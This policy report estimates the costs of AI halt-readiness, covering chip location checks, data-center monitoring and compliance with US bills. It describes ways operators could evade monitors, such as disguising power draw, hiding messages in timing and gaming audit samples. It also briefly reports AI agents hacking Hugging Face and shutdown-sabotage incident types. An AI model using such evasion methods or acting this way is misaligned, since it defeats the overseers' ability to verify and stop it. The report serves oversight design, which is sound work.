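The version of the Chip Security Act that eight lawmakers introduced in May 2025 would have made chipmakers include location technology before exporting, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Later versions gave them more ways to comply. Under Huizenga (2026), the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* that the bill's sponsor offered to the House defense bill in June, the security mechanism on an exported chip could be any of the following:

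- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic attestations, by a US-based company or another that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for
- timed-signal checks through secure software or firmware
- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The Secretary would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would amount to a chip registry for the rest of the world. The duties would fall on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, not on factories that only manufacture them.

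The amendment would do much less to support a halt. It would apply no requirements to chips inside the United States, where many of the largest data centers are. It disclaims any direction to require features that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and any mandate for location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Because these disclaimers are not bans, a Secretary might argue that other powers to impose such requirements remained. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

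Congress would also get the cost figures it now lacks. The initial assessment would have to analyze the mechanisms' potential costs and recommend a set that is feasible and cost-effective. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary would study stronger mechanisms, including their effect on chip performance, any new vulnerabilities they might create and the expense of defeating them at scale. That expense matters as much as the price of the feature, because a $190 feature that a smuggler could disable for $50 would protect very little. The Secretary could require stronger mechanisms up to two years after an assessment, so chips might not carry them until about four years after the law passed.

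Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to these long deadlines and to the word "periodic", since a smuggler who knows when auditors will come can move things around beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about surprise is sound. It also affects the cost, because audits at unpredictable times need staff on call, whereas software can check a chip at any hour for almost nothing.

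The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes. On December 3 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. As of December 4 the final text was not public and the Act was not law.

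### The H20 and the cost of distrust

If foreign buyers distrust a chip, the lost sales could exceed the cost of any location or shutdown feature. The clearest example is the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. In July 2025, soon after Washington said it would again allow H20 sales, which it had restricted in April, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote control. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

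Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that August that the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if geopolitical issues eased. It sold about $50 million worth. The shortfall was two to five times the $950 million that the features would cost for 5 million chips in the illustration above.

Distrust explains only part of China's decision on the H20. China was promoting its own chipmakers, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had annoyed Beijing by saying that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chips. The backdoor complaint may have been a pretext for a decision officials had already made. Still, the Chip Security Act was only a bill at the time, and nobody had required a tracking feature on the H20. Chipmakers can lose sales because of distrust as soon as lawmakers discuss a feature, even if nobody ever builds it.

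Nvidia now has less to lose in China. It tells investors to expect no revenue from there, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter, Faisal reports. Another of the three bills would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Beijing has denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026), but a ban would remove Chinese buyers before they could object to a location check.

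It is unclear how buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Europe would react. If Nvidia keeps about 70 percent of a $30,000 price after manufacturing costs, each lost sale costs it $21,000. Losing 0.9 percent of sales, or about 45,000 chips out of 5 million, would then cost as much as the feature. But demand exceeds supply, and while that lasts Nvidia could sell most refused chips to other buyers and lose little. The lasting harm would come later, if suspicious buyers' spending had helped rivals improve their chips in the meantime. To guard against this, the June amendment would let the Secretary waive its requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, were inconsistent with national security and left a problem of foreign chips that other export controls could not solve.

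### New security flaws

Nvidia's main public objection to shutdown features is that they would make chips less secure. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued on the company's blog in August 2025 that hackers could find and use a kill switch built into every chip. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for investigators. The US government promoted that chip in the 1990s, but it failed after researchers found flaws in it.

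The argument is much stronger against shutdown than against location checks. Someone who stole a chip's location key could make that chip appear to be in the wrong place, but someone who stole the key that signs every license could stop all the chips. The cost formula assumes a 0.5 percent slowdown, which over a chip's working life of, say, four years equals about a week of lost use. One attack that idled every chip for a week would therefore cost owners about as much as the slowdown, not counting the losses to hospitals, banks and other customers whose services stopped. Splitting the key among several offices would reduce the risk, as would a grace period before a chip with an expired license stopped, but the grace period would delay a real halt by the same amount.

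Reber also distinguished hidden controls from optional software that the user manages. Fleet Intelligence fitted the second description while it was voluntary, but it fits less well now that Nvidia plans to make it a condition for foreign neoclouds.

The industry also objects that location checks are unproven. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, Newsroom America reports. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to claim that software checks on its newest chips are infeasible, but it does not show how well the software would resist a capable government.

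Supporters of the Act also point out that chips already send their owners temperature and power readings, so a location report would be a small addition. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the trade associations' demand for validation at global scale a catch-22, because they oppose the deployment that would provide it. Alphabet voluntarily does something similar to location tracking with its in-house AI chips to protect against theft, two sources told Reuters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

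Supporters' best answer on lost sales is that location checks could increase exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without them, the Bureau of Industry and Security must either restrict whole regions or approve sales and accept smuggling. The June amendment would have the Secretary recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms. There is a little evidence that sellers would accept the mechanisms in return for easier exports. In November 2026 the bureau began requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, who runs global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the extra compliance was time-consuming and might slow business, but that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get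 approved.

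## What it costs to monitor computing inside data centers

A location check can show that 10,000 chips are in a certain building, but not what they are doing there. The same chips can run existing models for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. If a halt meant switching everything off, inspectors would only have to check that the power stayed off. But governments would probably want people to keep using existing models, so someone would have to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

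*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with approval and monitoring, and let companies keep running existing models. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. A $10 billion data center with a working life of four years would waste about $208 million of capital for each month it sat idle, so even expensive monitoring could be worth buying.

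The cost of monitoring depends on how detailed the rules are. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing model is not doing dangerous research. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants evidence that can identify each calculation a model makes, because an agreement might also restrict which models companies run and what they use them for.

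### Power meters and network taps

The simplest instrument is an electricity meter. In large training runs thousands of chips work in step, so a site's power use is high and jumps up and down sharply. A site that answers customers' questions tends to use less power, and more evenly, according to the Institute for Progress. A meter reveals nothing about prompts or model weights. It is also cheap. A $10 billion site might hold 200,000 chips in 25,000 servers, and if metering cost $500 per server, the total would be $12.5 million, or about 0.1 percent of the site's cost. (The $500 is an assumption.)

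An operator can disguise the power pattern of AI training. In a 2026 experiment, an AI model wrote a training program whose power draw traced the outline of a reclining man. Every calculation was part of real training, and the program shaped its power draw only by changing the size and order of the steps. Disguises like this probably waste some computing, but a power meter alone would catch only operators who weren't trying to hide.

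Network taps give much better evidence. Each tap copies data and computes a hash from it, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The verifier receives only the hash and the time. The operator keeps the data and has to produce data matching any hash the verifier later asks about. Cankaya gives the cost of taps at several places in a data center as percentages, and the dollar figures below apply them to the $10 billion site.

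| Where the tap sits | What passes through it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers and staff instructions | Under $1 million |
| Links to storage | Models and datasets as chips load them, and new versions of a model as chips save them | $30–50 million |
| Optical links between groups of chips | Intermediate results that chips exchange, especially in training | $20–150 million |
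| Copper links inside a rack | The fastest exchanges between neighboring chips | Costly, with at least a year before manufacturing |

The outside links are cheap to monitor because text uses little bandwidth. Cankaya allowed for 100 times the expected traffic and needed about 150 processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical parts at $450 each. The total is about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for one of xAI's data centers.

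Every instruction to the chips has to come in from outside, so taps on the outside links could in principle be enough. But an operator could hide messages in the timing of the data or in packet labels, and nobody has measured how much would get through at a real site. Taps between groups of chips help guard against this, but some Google systems connect more than 9,000 chips in one group, so a whole training run could finish without any data crossing those taps. Failed taps would also cost money, since a group of 256 chips that might earn $100,000 a day would earn nothing while cut off.

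### Re-running a sample of the work

A record of the traffic is useful only if someone can check, by rerunning the declared program, that it produced that traffic. This is hard because language models do not always give the same output twice, even with every setting fixed. Computers round numbers off, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. That order changes with the number of customer requests a server processes together in a batch, which varies from moment to moment.

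A verifier could accept outputs that nearly match, but Cankaya (2026) warns in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that an operator could then hide messages in the small differences or add undeclared work to a batch.

The alternative is to make the software repeatable, which slows it down. Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that published a widely used method for this in 2025, reports an overhead of 5 percent in its own production training, and DeepSeek calls its overhead minimal. But when the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running models, added the same method, they could reduce the overhead only to about 34 percent, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Different software and workloads probably explain much of the gap. A government should not budget for 5 percent until someone has measured the overhead on the programs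 that large data centers run.

Two recent papers describe ways to bring the cost down. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that runs at normal speed, re-checks only the answers that need to be repeatable, and redoes any that fail. That suits a company that wants repeatable answers for its own audits, but it would save less in a halt, because a verifier who samples at random needs every answer to be repeatable. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) introduces a method that gave identical results for a model's main matrix calculations on three generations of Nvidia chips, with much less slowdown than the best earlier method. Identical results across generations matter because the verifier's chips may be older or newer than the operator's.

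Cankaya may have found a way to avoid the slowdown. If the operator records enough about how the software grouped the work, a verifier can reproduce the original rounding errors exactly, even on a different Nvidia chip, by imitating the original chip in software. The operator loses no speed, but the verifier needs extra computing for the imitation.

That extra computing need not be large. Suppose a site reserves 1 percent of its computing for checks, and each check takes ten times as much computing as the original work. The verifier can then re-run 0.1 percent of the work. An operator who slipped in 1,000 false pieces would have a 63 percent chance of getting caught, rising to 95 percent for 3,000 pieces. If the rules also limit how much computing each piece can use, 3,000 pieces would add up to far less computing than a large training run.

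A match proves only that the declared program ran. Someone still has to decide whether that program was allowed, which is easiest if the agreement lists approved models and code. The checking machine also needs the operator's model weights and customers' prompts. Cankaya proposes keeping this machine inside the monitored site, cut off from outside networks, and having each government's own hardware repeat the critical steps. If this isolation limited hidden leaks to 1,000 bits a second, copying out a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years. However, a short description of a secret training method would leak in minutes, so companies would still face some risk.

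Chips could also do undeclared work between checks and keep the results in memory. A verifier could prevent this by making the operator wipe the memory regularly and prove it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, which reports initial experiments on Nvidia H200 chips, estimates that a provable wipe of the newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks it would take about 43 minutes. Done weekly, the 24-hour wipe would use up a seventh of the site's capacity and the 43-minute wipe 0.4 percent, so it makes sense to move the disks out of the machines that need wiping.

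### Secure modes and cryptographic proofs

Nvidia's recent chips have a secure processing mode called Confidential Computing. It hides data from the building's owner and lets the chip sign a statement of what code it has loaded. The mode comes with the chip, so the equipment costs nothing extra, but each 1 percent loss of speed from using it would tie up $100 million at the example site.

An American regulator might accept such a statement from an American cloud company, but China probably would not. Anyone with Nvidia's secret keys could forge one, and Chinese officials could suspect Washington of having them. Researchers have also broken secure modes on many processors. Cankaya therefore refuses to rely on any single manufacturer. The mode can also interfere with other checks, because a tap on an encrypted link records data that the operator may be unable to decrypt for the verifier.

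Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip. The operator first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. A proof then shows that a given output came from that model. A zero-knowledge proof does this without disclosing anything else about the weights.

Specialists usually dismiss proofs as impractical because they take so much computing. In a 2026 test on very small models, proving one token (a word or part of a word) took more than a million times as long as producing it. But the verifier can pick tokens at random after the operator has committed to them, and the operator then has to prove only those. With a millionfold overhead, 0.1 percent of a site's computing would be enough to prove one token in a billion.

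Checking one token in a billion can still catch cheating, because large sites produce so many tokens. An operator who faked 3 billion of them would have a 95 percent chance of getting caught. At the speed Cankaya assumes for a 256-chip group, a site with 200,000 chips would produce 3 billion tokens in about ten seconds. The weaker point is how much data each faked token could hide. If a proof covers one step of the model's work, a fake step could smuggle out perhaps 30 kilobytes of intermediate results, so a billion of them would carry 30 terabytes. That is enough to copy a large model's training state two or three times, but far too little for the constant data exchanges of ordinary training. If each proof had to cover a whole 10,000-token prompt as well, the overhead would be up to 10,000 times greater.

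Proofs on larger models are still at an early stage. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) split one run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, into 163 chunks and proved five of them. This took 1,259 seconds on a server with ordinary processors and 2 terabytes of memory, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. The method always proves the first and last chunks, and the other three were a random sample. The chance of detecting a single false chunk in the middle would therefore have been 1.9 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take 160 separate audits of the same fault.

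Lim and Yong acknowledge several remaining problems. Their proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they may leak information about the weights. The proofs also cover a simplified version of the model, which uses less precise numbers. On TinyLlama, a much smaller model, the simplified version chose the same next token as the original about 85 percent of the time. A company would have to serve customers the simplified version for the proofs to apply to the model they use. If the operator can predict which chunks the verifier will pick, it can keep trying until the sample misses the false ones. On the small model GPT-2, each try took 12.5 milliseconds. Someone other than the operator therefore has to make the random choice, after the operator has committed.

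### The bill for a $10 billion data center

Lost throughput is easiest to compare with equipment costs when expressed as a share of capital. If the $10 billion site runs 5 percent slower, its owner has in effect spent $500 million on machinery that produces nothing. The illustrative figures below apply the overheads above to that site.

| Measure | Share of the site | Capital tied up |
|---|---|---|
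| Repeatable software, at Thinking Machines' overhead | 5% | $500 million |
| Repeatable software, at SGLang's overhead | 34% | $3.4 billion |
| Computing reserved for re-running work | 1% | $100 million |
| Computing reserved for proofs | 0.1% | $10 million |
| Weekly memory wipe, with disks | 14% | $1.4 billion |
| Weekly memory wipe, without disks | 0.4% | $43 million |
| Taps on outside, storage and optical links | 0.5–2% | $51–201 million |
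| Power meters | 0.1% | $12.5 million |

An operator who used taps, meters, re-running, the short wipe and repeatable software that slows computing by 5 percent would tie up about $710 million to $860 million, or 7 to 9 percent of the site. Cankaya thinks that companies and politicians would accept a cost below 10 percent and ideally below 1 percent. If exact re-running were possible without repeatable software, the total would fall to 2 to 4 percent. Research that removes the slowdown would therefore save more than research on cheaper taps or faster proofs.

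Staff add little to the cost of monitoring a site this large. Two posts filled around the clock would cost about $2.4 million a year at the Congressional Budget Office's rate of pay. Cankaya considers guards, cameras and occasional inspections essential, because someone who can rewire the building can bypass the taps. Officials would also have to investigate false alarms. If a site's system checked 5 million pieces of work a day and one in a million failed the check by accident, there would be five false alarms a day, and treating each as cheating could wreck an agreement.

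Spread over four years, the 5 percent slowdown costs $125 million a year, slightly more than quarterly inspections of all 500 sites in the earlier example would cost at the same rate of pay. A government could instead require taps and meters now and have operators switch on the repeatable software only when a halt began. The slowdown would then be an activation cost rather than a standing one, and a halt on training would free up chips to absorb some of it. But without regular drills, the software would get its first full-scale use in an emergency. Drills one day a month, for example, would cost about a thirtieth as much as running the software all the time.

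### Research and test equipment

Most of these methods are prototypes, and the research on them has to come before any halt. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification. At the $350,000 a year the institute budgets for a technical expert in government, all 50 would cost $17.5 million a year. A field ten times as large would cost $175 million a year.

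Hardware is expensive for small groups. A single advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster tens of millions. The Institute for Progress wants a consortium of government and industry to set up shared testbeds, with AI companies and hyperscalers lending the machines. A pilot data center would follow, to measure the cost of running all the parts together. Amodo and Lucid Computing already run small testbeds.

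It also proposes a contest in which teams get clusters of less than 1 megawatt each, sign mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. A full megawatt of H100s would cost about $31 million, so five teams could need up to $156 million of hardware, though the machines would still be useful for other work. Prizes for well-defined problems are much cheaper. An industry-funded contest paid out just over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography and got average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category. Even another elevenfold speedup would only reduce a millionfold overhead to around 90,000-fold.

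### Moving chips into declared sites

Taps and guards make sense at a site with 200,000 chips but would be far too expensive for a university department with 40, so a government that wants to monitor small clusters has to bring them together. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centers could stay in place under their existing owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

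The limit of 16 comes from the treaty's training thresholds. Sixteen H100s, at a realistic but optimistic speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. A higher limit would make secret training quicker, but a lower one would catch more hobbyists and be harder to enforce. The size limit also determines how many sites governments have to find:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Hardware cost | Power | Data centers of this size or larger worldwide | Difficulty of finding them |
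|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 100 MW | Fewer than 500 | Easy |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 10 MW | About 500 in 2023 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 1 MW | Thousands to tens of thousands | Unclear |
| 16 | $500,000 | 16 kW | Unknown | Hard |

The counts include data centers without AI chips, so they overstate the number of relevant sites. The cost of consolidation depends on how many clusters have between 16 and 1,000 chips, which nobody knows. Suppose there are 5,000 such clusters with an average of 100 chips. Moving the 500,000 chips at $1,000 each would cost $500 million. Housing them would take 500 megawatts of capacity, which would cost another $5 billion if new space cost $10 million per megawatt.

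Existing data centers might have some room for the chips, especially if a halt had idled part of their equipment. Otherwise the chips would have to stay switched off until new space was ready, and few companies could build a large data center within the 120-day deadline. If that took a year, the owners would lose a quarter of the chips' four-year life, or about $3.9 billion. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, in which case it might have to compensate owners for some of this loss.

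Leaving small clusters in place would be cheaper at first, at about $55 million a year for the short visits to 5,000 sites priced earlier. But inspectors cannot tell from a few short visits what chips do for the rest of the year. Governments could reasonably start with the largest sites and see how many small clusters a registry finds before requiring any to move. Scher and colleagues consider a similar staged schedule, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000, but warn that it would give governments more time to hide chips.

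The limit would probably also have to fall over time. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued through a halt, a limit of 1,000 chips would have to drop to 16 within four years to give the same protection.

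## What compliance costs AI developers and cloud companies

Companies that train models or rent out chips would have to pay for more than monitoring equipment. They would also have to report large training runs, identify their customers, keep records that an inspector can check, and be able to stop a model on a government's order. Most US agency estimates of the cost of similar paperwork are small. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the ability to stop models, though the leading developers already pay for some of what it requires.

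### Identifying cloud customers

A company that cannot buy chips can rent them, so a halt would have to cover cloud customers as well as chip owners. The most detailed official estimate of the cost of identifying cloud customers comes from the Department of Commerce (2024). The department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. The cloud companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help in cyberattacks.

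Commerce multiplied the number of firms by the hours each task takes and by the hourly wage of whoever does it. It doubled average wages to cover benefits and overhead, which gave $118 an hour for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. The high estimate for checking new customers, for example, is 1,837 firms × 1,000 new accounts × 0.33 hours × $118, or $71.5 million a year.

The total came to between about $270,000 and $171.7 million a year. Most of that 600-fold gap comes from the number of firms. The low figure covers 25 known providers. The high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although Commerce thought most of them do not resell cloud computing. The rest comes from assumptions about the work each firm would do. For a firm that had to do every task, Commerce's inputs give these yearly costs, with one-time tasks spread over ten years:

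| Task | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $240 | $240 |
| Writing an identification program | $1,256 | $1,256 |
| Checking new customers (100 or 1,000 a year) | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| Updating the program | $4,872 | $39,624 |
| Certifying compliance each year | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $2,093 | $2,093 |
| Processing reports | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| Total | $18,168 | $96,770 |

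The weakest assumption is the number of customers. The low estimate implies 2,000 new foreign accounts a year across the American industry, which is hard to believe when four large companies that sell worldwide dominate the market. If each of the 25 providers opened 100,000 such accounts a year, the checks alone would cost $97 million at Commerce's rate of $39 each. Software could probably do many of them for less than the cost of 20 minutes of a manager's time.

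Commerce's estimate covers only wages, with nothing for identity-checking software or secure storage. It also leaves out the foreign resellers' own costs, because Commerce did not know how many resellers there were. The largest omission may be lost sales. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, warned in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would hurt American cloud companies by making it look as if the US government were interfering with their foreign users. ITIF gave no figure for lost sales either, but the H20 affair makes the worry plausible.

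### Reporting large models and clusters

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a second proposal (Federal Register, 2024). It would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips. After each report, BIS would have sent questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and safety test results, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

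BIS put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies and gave no breakdown. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter. At Commerce's wage figures for managers and lawyers, the whole industry would pay $590,000 to $785,000 a year.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Even if annual reporting cut the work by three-quarters, it would save the industry less than $600,000 a year. The estimate would have to be a hundred times too low before the cost mattered to companies that spend billions on computing. They have more reason to worry about confidentiality, since their answers would describe their most valuable secrets and how they guard them.

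The proposal went no further under the Biden administration. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as not finalized in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The customer-identification proposal relied on the same order, but also on one from Trump's first term. Commerce does not appear to have finalized that proposal either.

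Halt-readiness infrastructure would require reports from far more companies. If 10,000 data centers above 1 megawatt spent eight hours each per quarter on a report, at $118 an hour, the total cost would be $38 million a year, more than the $22 million the government might spend on reading the reports. If each site needed as many hours as BIS expected of the largest developers, the cost would be $393 million. A short form for small sites would therefore save companies more than a change from quarterly to annual reports would save the largest developers.

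### The January 2026 export conditions

The customer checks and laboratory tests that Washington attached to some chip sales in January 2026 are in force, unlike the two proposals. They apply to Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips bound for China and Macau. An exporter must certify, among other things, that

- its shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of its American shipments
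- the buyer screens remote users and limits their access
- an independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States and with no financial interest in the sale, has tested the chips there before export

The laboratory may test a sample instead of every chip. The exporter must also list remote users with ties to any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) estimates the extra burden at 28.3 hours a year for the whole industry. However, BIS expected 100 more license applications a year at 29.7 minutes each, which would total 49.5 hours, and the document does not explain the difference. With either total, the cost is under $6,000 a year.

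The figure is so low because BIS counted only the time needed to fill in the form. Companies must also collect sales data, examine a customer's security and pay the laboratory. If each of the 100 applications required testing 20 chips at $1,000 each (the 20 chips and the $1,000 are assumptions), the testing would cost $2 million, several hundred times BIS's estimate for the paperwork. BIS did not have to estimate these other costs, because export rules are exempt from the procedures that would have required it to analyze small businesses' costs.

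Companies also take on legal risk when they sign the certificates. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists "certification risk" alongside the compliance burden. An exporter can count its own shipments, but it relies on the buyer for much of what it certifies about remote users.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The bill would cover a company only if it offers an AI system to others, training that system used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

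The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a covered company to be able to stop its model from answering, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider adding milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The rules would be due 90 days after the bill became law and the department's voluntary standards for shutting models down 180 days after, so companies might have to build their systems before they saw the recommended design.

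The Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown only after a "covered incident", meaning sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, or a loss of control. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and logs, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm its compliance, which the department would verify. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an order up to $20 million a day.

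The fine would be largest relative to revenue for the smallest covered companies. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum would be about 15 times daily revenue. If a company had more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue, its revenue from ignoring an order would exceed the fine. The department could still ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

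The bill would provide only part of what a halt needs. A government could not use it to pause AI development before anything went wrong, and the listed powers concern running models, not training new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* notes that the July escape would probably not have counted, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Models that anyone can download could not be recalled, and most would fall outside the bill anyway. Astral Codex Ten puts the training cost of the most recent ones at more than $100 million, enough for the computing test, but a developer that gives its model away may not earn $500 million from it.

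The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. He will have more influence in the new Congress, since House Democrats, who will then control the chamber, elected him to their fourth-ranking post on November 18.

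Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would affect compliance costs by determining how many sets of rules companies face. As introduced, it would bar states from adding their own duties on risk reporting, audits and incident reports. On November 19, one of its sponsors proposed letting states keep stricter laws, a change Lieu also favors. Under that version, a company could have to satisfy both federal rules and those of the strictest states. Companies already deal with overlapping rules. OpenAI, for example, has a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act, separate from its own safety policy, which uses different definitions.

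### What developers can already stop

OpenAI said in November 2026 that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behavior, and a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. The expensive part is the software that reads models' step-by-step reasoning. If it adds 20 percent to the computing a job needs, it would add $20 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

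Companies have also shown that they can pause training. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI acted after the July hack and after tests suggested that a coming model might be dangerously good at hacking.

Stopping a model for only some users has proved harder. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until July 1. Better customer records would have let Americans keep their access. Identifying customers would add to the standing cost of halt-readiness but could reduce the activation cost of a partial halt.

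OpenAI built its shutdown and monitoring systems before any federal law required them, so the AI Kill Switch Act would add costs mainly through reports, audits and a duty to keep those systems running. That duty could become expensive if a company later wanted to drop its controls to keep up with a rival. Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers able to shut down their systems would ship faster and win more customers. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Cautious customers such as banks may well prefer a supplier with good controls, but if the gain were large and certain, developers would seek it without a law.

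Customers would have costs too. TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to consider suppliers' ability to intervene in AI systems when writing contracts, even before any law requires it. A hospital or airline that depended on a covered model would want a backup, and no official estimate includes the cost of maintaining one.

### Whether fixed costs favor large firms

Critics of regulation often argue that large companies can absorb compliance costs that would put small ones out of business. A hypothetical tested shutdown system shows when this is true. Suppose 20 engineers spend a year building the system at $500,000 each, and the company spreads that $10 million over four years. Each year, the company also spends $5 million on ten more people to staff two posts around the clock and $1.6 million on five lawyers at Commerce's rate. These fixed costs total $9.1 million a year. The company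 also cuts off its customers for an hour each quarter as a drill and loses that hour's revenue.

| Yearly revenue from the model | Fixed cost | Drills | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $9.1 million | $0.02 million | 18% |
| $500 million | $9.1 million | $0.2 million | 1.9% |
| $20 billion | $9.1 million | $9.1 million | 0.09% |

The smallest company the AI Kill Switch Act would cover would pay about 20 times as large a share of its revenue as a $20 billion company. But the bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, which would have the most trouble bearing the cost. That threshold is more than ten times the $47 million at which the Small Business Administration stops counting a computing company as small. A company just below the threshold would have some reason to stay there, but a weak one, because compliance would cost only 1.9 percent of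 its revenue. Splitting the business in two would not help, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue together.

The largest costs grow with the amount of computing, so they do not fall disproportionately on small developers. If monitoring cost 20 percent of computing spending, a developer that spends $50 million on computing would pay $10 million and one that spends $5 billion would pay $1 billion. Small developers would still have to write or buy the monitoring software.

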